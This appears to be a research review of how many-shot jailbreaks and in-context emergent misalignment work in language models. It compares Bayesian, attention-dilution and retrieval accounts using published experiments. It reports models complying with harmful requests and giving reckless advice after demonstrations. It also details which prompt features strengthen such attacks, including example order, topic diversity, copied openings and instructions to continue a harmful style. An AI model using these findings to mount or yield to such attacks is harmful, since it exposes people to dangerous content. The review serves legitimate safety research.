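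Both mechanisms therefore give an exponent of 1 for every model. But Anil and colleagues found that the exponent differed between models of different sizes, which neither mechanism explains on its own. The calculations hold only for large n, so slopes measured over a limited range could differ somewhat from 1. Anil and colleagues left testing both mechanisms to later work.

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) reject this explanation in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*. They argue that curves from real models level off at both ends, whereas the mechanisms predict levelling off only in long prompts. This objection doesn't work against dilution. In the example above, the missing share of attention is 20/(n + 20) = (1 + n/20)^(−1), which is the bounded power law with an exponent of 1 and levels off at both ends. Most of the differences they found between the formulas on real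 models also weren't statistically significant.

### Why the shape doesn't identify the mechanism

Other accounts also lead to power laws. Suppose the model's response is decided by a vote in which each harmful example adds one unit of weight to complying and refusal has a fixed weight B. The probability P of complying after n examples is then n/(n + B), and −log P shrinks roughly as B/n in long prompts. Implicit gradient descent is also compatible with the law, since the loss in ordinary training often falls as a power law in the amount of data.

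An average over many problems can follow a power law even when no single problem does. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) studies repeated attempts at the same problem, including attempts to jailbreak models. For each problem, the negative log of the success rate falls exponentially with the number of attempts, but the negative log of the average success rate falls as a power law because a few problems have very low success rates. One Llama model lacked this tail of hard problems and didn't show the power law.

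Similar arithmetic could apply to examples in a prompt. Suppose −log P falls exponentially on every question, but at different rates. If the rates follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.2 per example, the average of −log P over questions falls as 1/(1 + n/5), which is again a bounded power law. After 45 examples, the average is a tenth of its starting value, while −log P on a question with the mean rate would have fallen to about a ten-thousandth. Other distributions of rates give other exponents.

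The curves Anil and colleagues fitted are averages over questions, so they can't rule this out. Curves for single questions would be better evidence.

The published rates count against the simplest form of voting, in which each example adds equal weight and refusal has a fixed weight. The odds of complying should then be proportional to the number of examples. Averaged over the four categories in the first table, the rate of harmful answers rose from 0.6% after eight examples to 29% after 64, which means the odds rose almost seventyfold for an eightfold increase in examples. Between 64 and 205 examples, the odds grew about in proportion, by a factor of 3.6 for 3.2 times as many examples.

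Differences between questions don't explain the early rise, because mixing easy and hard questions can only make the average odds grow more slowly. A retrieval account could explain it by assuming that the model has to overcome refusal at several tokens in a row, with a separate vote at each one. This explanation is plausible, but nobody predicted it.

### A Bayesian law for two tasks

Arora and colleagues derive a curve from Bayesian assumptions instead. Suppose the model has learned two tasks, complying and refusing, with prior probabilities ρ₁ and ρ₂. A harmful example has probability p₁ if the task is complying and p₂ if the task is refusing.

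After n such examples, the weight on complying is proportional to ρ₁ × p₁ⁿ, and the weight on refusing is proportional to ρ₂ × p₂ⁿ. The probability of one more harmful answer is the average of p₁ and p₂ with these weights:

```
P(next) = ( ρ₁ p₁^(n+1) + ρ₂ p₂^(n+1) ) / ( ρ₁ p₁^n + ρ₂ p₂^n )
```

The derivation assumes that all examples are identical and that each one produces one update. But an example can consist of many tokens, and some examples are more informative than others. To allow for this, Arora and colleagues multiply n, the number of examples already seen, by an efficiency coefficient that they estimate from the data.

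Suppose the odds start at 1000 to 1 against complying, p₁ is 0.8 and p₂ is 0.01. Each example is then 80 times as likely if the task is complying than if it is not, so an ideal learner would favour complying after two examples. With an efficiency of 0.1, the probability of a harmful answer is 1% with no examples, 7% after ten, 69% after twenty and 80% after thirty, where it levels off.

Arora and colleagues estimated an efficiency of 0.035 for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on harmful requests, which means the model behaved like an ideal learner that had seen about one example for every 29 in the prompt. The Bayesian theory doesn't predict this number.

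### Fitting a curve and extending it

To compare the laws, Arora and colleagues trained small transformers on artificial sequences from five random processes. They measured each law's typical error as a fraction of the average probability. The Bayesian law had no advantage when they fitted the laws to whole curves, with an error of 0.0279 against 0.0274 for the power law. It did best when they fitted only the first 5% of each curve and predicted the rest, with an error of 0.0493 against 0.0621.

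That advantage disappears with a little more data. The next table shows their results averaged over models of five depths. The logistic law is an S-shaped function of log n.

| Share of curve fitted | Bayesian | Power law | Bounded power law | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.049 | 0.062 | 0.114 | 0.081 |
| 10% | 0.044 | 0.042 | 0.057 | 0.061 |
| 20% | 0.035 | 0.034 | 0.036 | 0.035 |
| 50% | 0.029 | 0.029 | 0.029 | 0.029 |

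The lead at 5% also depends on how the parameters are constrained. With five processes, the full Bayesian law has 31 parameters, and Arora and colleagues reduced the number by requiring some of them to be equal. Another way of reducing the number gave an error of 0.060, barely better than the power law, and leaving all the parameters free gave 0.182, the worst result of any formula. The artificial data also suit the Bayesian law particularly well, because each sequence comes from one of a few hidden processes.

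A safety team would want to predict a model's behavior on long prompts from its behavior on short ones, but on real models Arora and colleagues only fitted whole curves. They tested seven instruction-tuned Gemma and Llama models with up to 405 billion parameters. The average error was 0.163 for the Bayesian law and 0.168 for the power law, and the logistic law did slightly better than both.

All the laws did much worse on harmful requests than on personality questions. For Llama 3.1 8B, the Bayesian law's error was 0.19 on harmful requests and about 0.02 on each of the three sets of personality questions. For one small Gemma model, the error on harmful requests was 1.2, so the typical error exceeded the average probability. Dividing the error by the average probability exaggerates it when a model rarely complies, but such results are still a poor basis for forecasting.

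The measure also favours copying, because for harmful requests Arora and colleagues recorded only the probability of a fixed opening phrase that every example shared. An induction head could raise that probability without changing what the model infers about the kind of assistant it is. They conclude that their results are compatible with Bayesian learning, but don't claim to have proved that the model learns this way.

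### Evidence that counts for less as it repeats

Zhang and colleagues use a simpler Bayesian law, in which every harmful example adds the same amount to the log-odds of a harmful mode. Their measurements suggest that later examples add less. If the harmful mode always complies and the safe mode never does, the compliance rates for GPT-5.4 imply that the first four examples added 1.22 nats, the next four 0.30 and the last four 0.46. The law can fit some slowing if the harmful mode often refuses, but that requires another adjustable parameter.

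The belief model of Bigelow and colleagues has the slowing built in. Its full form adds a term for steering to the formula given earlier:

```
log-odds of the persona = b + a × m + γ × N^(1−α)
```

Here m is the strength of the steering, and a is the effect of each unit of steering. As before, b is the log of the prior odds and the last term is the evidence from N examples. The model changes sides when the total is zero, which happens at

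```
N* = ( −(b + a × m) / γ )^(1/(1−α))
```

In the earlier example, b is −6.91 (1000 to 1 against), γ is 0.693 and α is 0.5, so the crossover comes at (6.91/0.693)², or about 99 examples. Steering that adds 2 nats towards the persona lowers the crossover to about 50, and steering that subtracts 2 nats raises it to about 165. A modest change in the prior can therefore greatly change the number of examples needed to reach the crossover.

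The discount for repeated evidence comes from *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025), which derived it for examples seen in training, not in a prompt. The derivation assumes that loss falls as a power law. If the nth example contributes an amount proportional to n^(−α), the total over N examples grows as N^(1−α). Bigelow and colleagues apply the same discount to examples in a prompt, citing the power laws that Anil and colleagues found. Their model assumes the power law, so it can't explain it.

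The result doesn't quite agree with the assumption either. With the numbers above and no steering, −log P is about 0.68 nats at 100 examples. At 400 examples, the belief model reduces it to about 0.001 nats, but a power law with an exponent of 0.5 and no floor would only halve it to 0.34. Averaging over questions with different priors would narrow the gap, but testing a few single questions at these lengths could show which formula is closer.

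### What the belief model predicted

To get the correlation of 0.98 mentioned earlier, Bigelow and colleagues repeatedly fitted the formula on nine-tenths of their steering strengths and predicted Llama-3.1-8B's answers for the rest. The predicted crossover points correlated with the measured ones at 0.97. The formula predicted the answers of Qwen-2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-70B about as well, although the correlation for Qwen's crossover points was lower, at 0.91. Llama-3.1-70B adopted the personas after only a few examples, which fits Anil and colleagues' finding that larger models learn faster.

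Every fit used data from all the prompt lengths, so none tested whether the formula could predict results for long prompts from short ones. High correlations are also easier to get when behaviour ranges from almost never to almost always, because any curve that rises at about the right place will correlate well with the data.

The more specific prediction is that the effects of steering and examples add together, and this held for moderate steering. With strong steering, the answers moved towards 50%, even in long prompts. In another model, phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect. Bigelow and colleagues also report that their formula fits averages of the model's behaviour better than the raw data.

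The questions are much simpler than a real jailbreak. Each asks whether the model would make a certain statement, and only "yes" and "no" count as answers. The right answer for the persona is "yes" half the time, so a model can't succeed by always copying the same word. But the model never has to write anything dangerous, and refusing isn't one of the options. A formula that predicts when a model will claim to be a narcissist may therefore not predict when it will give harmful instructions, and the poor fits that Arora and colleagues found on harmful requests add to this doubt.

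### Growth beyond a fixed attention budget

The steady growth up to 205 examples is hard to reconcile with Gao and Gao's findings on their lookup circuit. Their formula for the circuit overestimated attention to matching labels when prompts grew from twelve demonstrations to eighteen. The dilution mechanism requires the first token's share of attention to shrink as examples are added, but that share stayed the same in the sharpest reader heads.

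Averaging doesn't have this problem, because a head can split a fixed amount of attention among more examples and still carry a more accurate average. But averaging doesn't easily explain the size of the change. If the average of many examples is enough to make a model comply, one typical example should often be enough too, since it differs from that average only by random error. Yet Claude 2.0 almost never complied with a harmful request after a single example. Averaging could still explain this if most examples carried almost no signal and a few carried a lot.

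Later examples might also store a clearer signal because they can attend to earlier ones. The long-prompt experiments by Bertsch and colleagues make this less likely, at least for classification, because performance hardly changed when examples could not attend to distant ones.

The two tasks may also be too different to compare, because the examples in a jailbreak prompt compete with a refusal, which appears in none of them. If Claude 2.0 has readers, they might spread their attention differently over 200 dialogues than Qwen's do over eighteen sentences. Anil and colleagues did not measure attention patterns, so the evidence for a fixed budget still comes only from short lists of labels.

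## Harmful, harmless and off-topic examples in one prompt

A model could learn from a prompt full of harmful answers that the assistant answers questions on one topic, that it answers dangerous questions, or just that it answers questions. If every example shows the behaviour the query asks for, all three possibilities predict the same result. Researchers can tell them apart by changing the topic of the examples or by adding harmless examples.

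### Harmful examples on the wrong topic

Anil and colleagues tried to get deceptive content from Claude 2.0 with three kinds of prompt. The first contained examples of deception, the second contained only examples from the discrimination category, and the third contained a mix of examples from every harmful category except deception. The discrimination examples failed, but the mixed examples worked about as well as the deception examples.

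Literal induction ignores the topic, so it predicts that all three prompts will work, and the failure of the discrimination examples counts against it. A vote weighted by topical similarity predicts that failure, but it also predicts that the diverse examples will do worse than the matched ones. The weighted vote could still explain the diverse examples' success if some of them happened to resemble the target. This is possible because the categories overlap. For example, one sample answer in the illegal-goods category involves forged documents.

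Lookup by a broader class, such as "harmful request", wrongly predicts that the discrimination examples would work, because they match the query fully. A narrower class, "request for instructions to do wrong", could explain all three results, because the sample request on deception asks for instructions while the one on discrimination asks for an argument. But nobody has measured which class the model uses, and this one was chosen to fit the results.

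The Bayesian account can explain the results if the model assigns a higher probability to an assistant with one bad habit than to an assistant with no limits. The next table shows an invented case in which each harmful answer doubles the weight of every hypothesis that predicts the assistant would give that answer.

| Hypothesis about the assistant | Starting weight | After 30 discrimination examples | After 10 discrimination examples and 20 on other harmful topics |
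|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses every harmful request | 1000 | 1000 | 1000 |
| Answers only discriminatory requests | 10 | 10 × 2³⁰ | 10 × 2¹⁰ |
| Answers anything | 1 | 2³⁰ | 2³⁰ |
| Probability of "answers anything" | 0.1% | 9% | Over 99.9% |

More discrimination examples would never raise the probability above 9%, because they fit "answers only discriminatory requests" and "answers anything" equally well. Examples on other topics rule out "answers only discriminatory requests". But if "answers anything" had started with more weight than the other hypothesis, the discrimination examples alone would have worked too.

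Other accounts can also explain why diversity helps. A function vector that averages varied examples would keep mainly what they have in common, and models trained on varied data usually generalise better than models trained on one topic. The test is therefore stronger evidence against literal induction than for any one alternative.

Deception was also a favourable case. In Anil and colleagues' further tests, leaving out the target topic made the attack less effective in most categories, although its success still rose with the number of examples. In a separate replication on HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, examples from the query's own category worked better than mixed ones, especially in short prompts. This may be partly because some of the same-category prompts repeated requests when the category had too few. Topical similarity still seems to matter somewhat, and most when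 there are few examples, as in ordinary classification.

### Varying the number of harmful topics

Zhang and colleagues kept the number of harmful examples at eight and drew them from one, two, four or eight categories. With text attacks, GPT-5.4's rate of harmful answers rose from 26% with one category to 42% with eight, and Gemini 3.5's rose from 28% to 44%. Their Bayesian account predicts this increase, but a similarity vote could predict it too, because a prompt that covers more categories is more likely to include the query's category.

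To represent diversity, they subtract a penalty from the log-odds for every pair of similar harmful examples. The number of pairs grows much faster than the number of examples, so the attack should eventually weaken as same-topic examples accumulate. If each example adds 1 nat and each pair on the same topic subtracts 0.1, ten same-topic examples add 5.5 nats in total, but twenty add only 1. In experiments by Anil and colleagues, however, matched examples kept getting more effective up to 205, so a fixed penalty for each pair can't be right for long prompts.

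Their forecasting test has a similar weakness. They fitted an ordinary logistic regression to some of their measurements and predicted the rest with an average error of about 3 percentage points. The regression gives the harmful share of the prompt its own separate effect, but in the Bayesian formula they derive, that effect depends on how many examples there are. So the forecast, though accurate, tested the regression rather than the theory.

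### Three hypotheses about mixed examples

Sihui Dai and Mann Patel studied harmless examples more directly in *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*. Their harmless demonstrations pair an ordinary request with a helpful answer, and their harmful ones pair a harmful request with an answer that doesn't refuse. The assistant complies in both. They compared three hypotheses about what determines whether a model answers a new harmful query:

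- **Total count.** Only the number of demonstrations matters, so ten harmful and twenty harmless ones have the same effect as thirty harmful ones.
- **Harmful count.** Only the harmful demonstrations matter.
- **Joint count.** Both kinds matter, and the harmless ones can either raise compliance (amplification) or lower it (dilution).

Literal induction implies the total-count hypothesis, since every answer follows the same speaker marker. Lookup keyed on harmfulness implies the harmful-count hypothesis, and so does the simplest Bayesian account. In that account, a safe assistant answers harmless questions as readily as an unrestricted one, so a harmless answer is no evidence of which one is answering. The joint-count hypothesis is easier to satisfy than the others because it allows an effect in either direction.

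Dai and Patel tested four models with up to 128 demonstrations. They tried each of 1,404 harmful queries with two random selections of demonstrations. A classifier judged only whether each response was a refusal, so "compliance" means any response that wasn't a refusal, even one that would have been useless to a wrongdoer.

### What the harmless examples did

Dai and Patel first kept the total number of demonstrations fixed and varied the harmful share from none to all. For all four models, they rejected the total-count hypothesis, under which compliance would stay the same. In Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3.1-32B and Gemma-4-31B, compliance clearly varied with the harmful share at every prompt length.

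The evidence against the total-count hypothesis is much weaker for GPT-OSS-20B, whose compliance stayed low throughout. The differences were statistically significant at most lengths when the harmless examples were ordinary chat requests, but not at any length when they were harmful requests rewritten to be harmless, such as asking how to build a computer instead of a bomb. The lack of a significant difference in the second case isn't good evidence for the hypothesis either, because neither kind of example had much effect on this model.

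They then kept the number of harmful demonstrations at 8, 16 or 32, added harmless ones and fitted this formula:

```
log-odds of complying = β₀ + β₁ log(harmful + 1) + β₂ log(harmless + 1)
```

The sign of β₂ shows whether harmless examples raise or lower compliance. In the formula, the logarithm makes each added example matter less than the one before, so going from 0 to 3 harmless examples has the same effect as going from 3 to 15. The last column of the table gives the effect, calculated from the formula, of adding 31 harmless examples to a prompt with none.

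| Model | Compliance with no demonstrations | β₂ | Change in the odds of complying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.8% | −0.178 | −46% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 22.4% | −0.201 | −50% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 15.7% | −0.012 | −4%, not significant |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 10.3% | +0.032 | +12% |

The increase for GPT-OSS is very small in practice. If the model complied with 10.3% of requests, 31 harmless examples would raise that to about 11.4%. In Llama and Gemma the decrease is substantial, and a compliance rate of 50% would fall to about a third.

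The harmful-count hypothesis holds up in OLMo, but two models show dilution and one shows slight amplification. None of the accounts predicted these differences between models. Dai and Patel suggest that harmless answers strengthen a "helpful and harmless" persona in Llama and Gemma, but they proposed this after seeing the results.

Zhang and colleagues' data also show dilution. In their text condition, adding four benign examples to four harmful ones lowered the rate of harmful answers in all seven models, by 0.6 to 8 points. But they define a benign example as one more likely under the safe mode than under the harmful mode, and give refusals as an illustration. A drop in compliance is less surprising when the added examples are refusals, which directly contradict the harmful ones, than when they are helpful answers to ordinary questions.

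### How preference training changed the effect

The developers of OLMo published versions of the model from several stages of post-training, so Dai and Patel could see when the effect of harmless examples changed. After supervised training, when the model had learned only to imitate good answers, β₂ was +0.092. By the same calculation as in the table, 31 harmless examples would have raised the odds of complying with a harmful request by about 38%. After preference training, β₂ was −0.011 and no longer distinguishable from zero. A final stage of reinforcement learning reduced compliance overall but barely changed β₂.

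Harmless answers apparently made the supervised model more cooperative in general, and preference training removed this effect. Because the architecture and pretraining stayed the same, we can't explain the change just by how attention divides among examples. Post-training must have changed what information the model extracts from the examples or how it uses that information.

On a retrieval account, the model may have first grouped all helpful answers together and later separated them by the harmfulness of the request. On a Bayesian account, preference training may have made an assistant that answers everything seem less like an ordinary helpful one. Both explanations fit, but neither account predicted which stage of training would matter, and the evidence comes from only one model. In the paper's abstract, preference optimisation is "the critical training stage", which is a stronger claim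 than the later statement that it coincides with the change.

### Where the harmful examples stand

The order of the examples had a large effect on compliance in three of the four models and hardly any in GPT-OSS. With 32 examples of each kind, those three complied most when the harmful examples came last. Putting them last rather than first raised compliance by 35 points in Gemma, about 19 in Llama and about 13 in OLMo. Random and alternating orders gave results in between, and putting the harmful examples in the middle produced about as little compliance as putting them first.

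A vote with a recency term, like the one for label tasks, can produce this ranking. Suppose each step back from the query multiplies an example's weight by 0.85. The harmful examples then get 99% of the weight if they come last, about half if the two kinds alternate, 7% if they are in the middle and less than 1% if they come first. A process like training on one example at a time would also favour the last examples.

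The simplest Bayesian account predicts that the order of the examples has no effect. Zhang and colleagues also conclude that placement doesn't matter, after finding similar trends when they spread the same examples over several turns of a conversation. But they didn't compare harmful examples placed before harmless ones with the reverse order, so their experiment can't rule out the effect that Dai and Patel found.

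The recency vote doesn't explain every result. With 16 harmful and 48 harmless examples, Gemma complied with 51% of requests when the harmful examples came last and with 22–32% in the other orders, as expected. But Llama complied slightly more when the harmful examples came first (19.7%) than when the order was random (15.8%), even though a random order puts some harmful examples near the query. Dai and Patel suggest that a few harmful examples may have less effect when harmless ones surround them. If so, neighbouring examples affect one another, which a simple vote leaves out.

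### Copying the format without complying

If a model complies because it copies the start of earlier answers, it should comply when it copies that start and refuse when it doesn't. To test this, Dai and Patel began every demonstrated answer with either "Answer:" or "Sure I can help with that!". They measured separately how often the model used the same opening and how often it complied. The results below are for prompts with 32 examples of each kind.

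Llama often copied the opening from the examples but still refused. "Answer:" appeared in 86.9% of its refusals, and even the cheerful agreement appeared in 51.5%. When only 16 of the 64 examples were harmful, Llama still copied "Answer:" about nine times in ten, but it complied less often than with no examples.

Gemma, by contrast, used the cheerful opening in 52.1% of the answers in which it complied, but in only 0.1% of its refusals. Dai and Patel conclude that a decision to refuse overrides everything Gemma has learned about format. Alternatively, writing the opening could make Gemma more likely to comply. The results for the neutral opening can't distinguish between these explanations, because Gemma rarely copied it in any kind of answer.

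Using the cheerful opening in the examples raised compliance by 9–16 points in Llama and OLMo, as literal copying predicts, but lowered it by 19–23 points in Gemma. Dai and Patel suggest that the phrase may have made Gemma more cautious or disrupted its usual way of answering.

Literal copying can therefore explain why a model repeats an opening, but not whether it then complies. Llama's results also complicate the idea that safety training affects only the first few tokens of an answer, because a model that depended on those tokens shouldn't so often refuse after agreeing to help.

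### Competition for attention or evidence of a persona

Dilution in Llama and Gemma has two plausible explanations. Harmless examples might take attention away from the harmful ones, or they might be evidence that this assistant is harmless.

Gao and Gao's lookup formula shows how harmful and harmless examples would compete for attention. Suppose the prompt has 16 harmful examples that match the query, each with a score of 2, and the first token and other text contribute 20 to the denominator. The harmful examples then receive 86% of the attention. Adding 48 harmless examples that don't match lowers their share to 63%. This can reduce compliance only if the model copies something different from the harmless examples than from the harmful ones. If it copied only "the assistant complied" from both kinds, the shift in attention wouldn't matter.

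The persona explanation also needs an extra assumption, because a harmless answer fits a safe assistant and an unrestricted one equally well. The questions might distinguish the two. If conversations with an unrestricted assistant tend to contain mostly harmful requests, a run of ordinary requests suggests that the conversation is not with an unrestricted assistant.

One of Dai and Patel's results supports the persona explanation. With 16 harmful and 48 harmless examples, Llama's compliance was 10.5 points lower than with no examples. Competition for attention can cancel the effect of the harmful examples, but it can't by itself push compliance below the rate with no examples. The harmless examples seem to have made refusal more likely. The harmful examples came last in these prompts, so their distance from the end of the prompt doesn't explain the drop.

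Dai and Patel found the same trends with three kinds of harmless examples: ordinary chat, harmless requests that look dangerous, and harmful requests rewritten to be harmless. If examples competed through surface similarity, the rewritten requests should have diluted the harmful examples more than the other two kinds did. The total number of examples was fixed, so each added harmless example replaced a harmful one. The results therefore confirm that harmful and harmless examples have different effects, but they don't show whether the rewritten requests cause more dilution.

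Prompt length is another possible cause. *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that context length can weaken refusal even without harmful examples, which no account based on copying examples predicts. But *When Refusals Fail* (2025) found that adding irrelevant text made GPT-4.1-nano refuse more often, while GPT-5's refusal rate stayed high. An experiment on dilution therefore has to control for length.

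*LongGuard* (2026) did this for guardrail models, which classify text as safe or unsafe. When researchers lengthened the input from about 250 to 32,000 tokens by adding harmless text around the unsafe text, the percentage of unsafe samples that the models detected fell from 76% to 25%. When they repeated the unsafe text instead, it fell only from about 85% to 68%. Most of the loss therefore came from the shrinking share of unsafe text, and a smaller part from length. Detecting unsafe text is a different task from learning from examples, but the same method could separate the explanations for dilution.

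The experiment would keep the harmful examples fixed at the end of the prompt and put one of three additions of equal length before them:

| Addition | If harmless examples compete for attention | If they are evidence of a persona |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prose without an assistant | Lowers compliance if it draws as much attention | Little effect |
| Harmless questions answered by the assistant | Lowers compliance, but not below the rate with no examples | Lowers compliance, possibly below that rate |
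| The same questions answered by a character in a story | Lowers compliance about as much as when the assistant answers | Much less effect than when the assistant answers |

Researchers would also need to measure attention, because the model may not attend equally to prose and dialogue. They could then restore the harmful examples' original share of attention while leaving the harmless ones in the prompt. If compliance returned to its earlier level, competition for attention would explain the dilution. If it stayed low, the harmless examples must be affecting the answer in some other way, and comparing the assistant with the story character would show whether the speaker's identity matters.

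## Narrow bad examples that change behaviour on unrelated questions

The examples in a many-shot jailbreak resemble the harmful request that follows them. But in emergent misalignment, which researchers first found after fine-tuning, training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour changes how a model answers harmless questions about other things. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o to write insecure code. The model then gave misaligned answers to a set of unrelated questions 20% of the time, up from 0%.

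Afonin and others reported in 2026 that narrow bad examples in the prompt can also change a model's behaviour on unrelated questions, without any change to its weights. They explain this as a conflict between safety and following the context, and found that instructions to put the context first strengthened the effect. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, object that this explanation leaves "context" undefined, because the same text can be presented to a model as behaviour to imitate or as a document to consult.

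### Why similarity explains little

In an example from one of the narrow datasets, a parent asks about a savings account for a child's education and is told to buy cryptocurrency. One test question is about feeling isolated after moving abroad. The two have almost nothing in common, so a vote weighted by similarity should give the example little influence on the answer.

Suppose a prompt has eight such examples, and the first token and other text contribute 20 to the denominator of the attention formula. If each example has a score of 3, the eight together get 89% of the attention. If the query resembles none of them and each score is −1, they get 13%.

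Even a head that attended to the examples would have nothing useful to copy, because "buy cryptocurrency" doesn't answer a question about loneliness. For retrieval to explain this, the model would have to match the question to the examples on something broad, such as "request for advice", and copy something like "recklessness".

Similarity to the training data does matter after fine-tuning. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) used the original model's activations to measure how close each of 822 test prompts was to the harmful training data. The fine-tuned models tended to give more harmful answers to closer prompts. The rank correlation between distance and harm averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset.

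Li and colleagues also gave four models eight demonstrations of malicious answers instead of fine-tuning them. The average correlation was then +0.43, so more distant prompts tended to get worse answers. But they apparently still measured distance from the insecure code used in fine-tuning, and the demonstrations were about other things. The test therefore doesn't show whether closeness to the demonstrations matters, and it isn't strong evidence against retrieval by similarity.

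### The same answers as demonstrations or documents

Liu and colleagues put eight harmful answers at a time into a prompt for Gemini 3.1 Pro, either as demonstrations or as documents. The answers gave risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports. In the demonstration format, each answer followed the user's question, and the prompt ended with an open slot for the assistant's next answer. In the document format, the same answers appeared word for word as excerpts to consult, without the users' questions.

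Each prompt ended with one of 64 test questions. Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, judged whether the answer was both coherent and misaligned. Liu and colleagues repeated this with ten sets of examples that didn't overlap. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers, first for all the questions and then for the 35 that have nothing to do with money, physical risk, medicine, crime or people in crisis.

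| Examples | Questions | As demonstrations | As documents | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | All 64 | 30.6 | 0.6 | 30.0 (19.8 to 41.1) |
| Finance | 35 unrelated | 28.6 | 1.1 | 27.4 (14.9 to 41.4) |
| Sports | All 64 | 32.3 | 0.8 | 31.6 (22.0 to 41.6) |
| Sports | 35 unrelated | 31.4 | 1.4 | 30.0 (17.7 to 43.1) |

The difference was positive for all ten sets in both domains. Human annotators who didn't know which prompt had produced each answer found almost the same gap in a sample of 320 answers. With the demonstrations in the prompt, Gemini answered the question about moving abroad by recommending cutting off all contact with friends and family, but with the documents it suggested learning a few phrases of the language.

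These figures also provide a rough test of whether similarity explains the effect. They imply that the 29 questions left out of the unrelated set got misaligned answers about 33% of the time in both domains, only slightly more often than the unrelated ones. A similarity vote predicts a much larger difference. The test is rough because many of the 29 questions aren't close to the examples either. For instance, a medical question has little to do with investing.

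### Which part of the framing matters

The two prompts differ in who seems to be speaking, but the documents also lack the questions, the repeated format and the open slot. To separate these features, Liu and colleagues presented one set of financial answers in eight ways, with 128 responses for each.

| Presentation of the harmful answers | Misaligned responses |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 37.5% |
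| Documents | 0.0% |
| Documents without a header | 0.0% |
| Questions and answers, labelled as negative examples | 0.0% |
| Questions and answers, labelled as other people's cases | 0.8% |
| Log of an assistant's answers | 3.9% |
| The same log, with an instruction to continue its style | 52.3% |
| Documents, with an instruction to continue their style | 68.0% |

Neither the question-and-answer format nor a label saying that an assistant wrote the answers is enough by itself to change behaviour on unrelated questions. Even documents have this effect when the model is instructed to continue the style.

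That instruction did not produce misaligned answers without harmful content. Liu and colleagues wrote safe documents of almost the same length as the harmful ones and tested both kinds on the 35 unrelated questions. With the instruction, the harmful documents led to misaligned answers 54.3% of the time in both domains, and the safe ones led to none.

Liu and colleagues point out that ordinary instruction-following would also produce this result. A model told to continue the attitude of reckless advice will be reckless if it obeys. Prompts with an explicit instruction are therefore weak evidence about in-context learning. The original demonstrations are more informative because they contain no such instruction.

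Mixing in safe documents also weakens the broad effect. Liu and colleagues built a collection of half harmful and half safe documents, and used a search system to choose eight for each question. With the instruction to continue, Gemini gave unsafe answers to 18.8% of finance questions and 54.5% of sports questions, compared with 1.0% and 2.6% without it. But when the system searched the financial documents for the full set of broad questions, only 4.5% of coherent answers were misaligned, and the increase wasn't statistically significant.

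### Real assistant turns and tool results

The demonstrations so far were text laid out like a conversation. Liu and colleagues also put the harmful answers into real earlier turns, either as the assistant's replies or as output from a software tool. They tested Gemini and Grok 4.1 on 35 new questions from a public collection designed to bring out bad traits. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers.

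| Model and examples | Assistant turns | Assistant turns, told to continue | Tool results | Tool results, told to continue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, finance | 4.8 | 52.4 | 0.0 | 44.8 |
| Gemini, sports | 1.0 | 45.7 | 1.0 | 45.7 |
| Grok, finance | 0.0 | 35.2 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Grok, sports | 0.0 | 19.0 | 0.0 | 1.9 |

Gemini followed the instruction regardless of who had supplied the harmful text. Grok followed it when the text was in the assistant's own turns, but almost never when it was in tool results. The evidence for this difference in Grok is fairly good but not conclusive, because the intervals exclude zero but the difference is not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

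The first column is the most surprising. Real assistant turns without an instruction made Gemini misaligned at most 4.8% of the time, while demonstrations written as text had made it misaligned 53–58% of the time for finance and 55–68% for sports on the same 35 questions, depending on the template. So Gemini was affected much more by text that looked like a pattern to complete than by a record of its own replies. The prompts also differ in other ways, since one ends with an open slot in a block of text and the other with an ordinary user message, but the gap is very large.

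### Models that resist and examples that stop working

Many models showed no effect. In a smaller test with 16 questions, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 gave no misaligned answers in either framing. On the full set, 10.9% of Grok's answers were misaligned after financial demonstrations, compared with 1.6% of Kimi K2.5's. Open-weight Qwen and Mistral models showed no consistent difference between demonstrations and documents, even with 128 examples. Most of these models refused or became incoherent.

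More examples didn't help with Gemini either. The table shows the percentage of coherent answers that were misaligned after financial demonstrations.

| Examples | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 48 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned | 40.6 | 39.7 | 39.7 | 27.4 | 9.4 | 14.1 | 7.8 |

This fall is the reverse of many-shot jailbreaking, and none of the accounts predicts it. Refusals rose as the prompts grew, so Gemini may have started to treat the prompt as an attack. Liu and colleagues used only one set of examples for this test and warn that the fall could come from the particular examples added or the length of the prompt.

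Resistance on one task also doesn't carry over to others. Rodríguez Salgado (2026), in *History Anchors*, gave 17 models a record of three harmful actions and asked them to choose the next action from two safe and two unsafe options. GPT-5.5 chose no unsafe actions in 100 scenarios, but it chose one 96% of the time when the prompt included a one-sentence instruction to stay consistent with the earlier strategy. When the three earlier actions were safe, no model given the same instruction chose an unsafe action more than 8% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose an unsafe action after harmful ones 76% of the time even without the instruction, although this fell to 47% when the options appeared in a different order.

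The choice in these scenarios continues the same story, so this isn't emergent misalignment. But it suggests that models differ in how readily they continue a harmful pattern without being told to. Gemini was the most susceptible model in both studies.

### What the accounts got right and wrong

The 30-point gap between demonstrations and documents rules out the explanation that Gemini copies from harmful content whatever its source, since the two should then have had similar effects. Literal induction predicts a gap, because only the demonstrations repeat the marker that comes before an answer. But it does not explain why the effect vanishes when a label describes the same questions and answers as negative examples.

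The Bayesian account predicts the gap most directly, because reckless answers are evidence about the assistant only if the assistant gave them. A safe assistant is as likely as a reckless one to be given bad documents, so the documents should not change the odds that the assistant is reckless.

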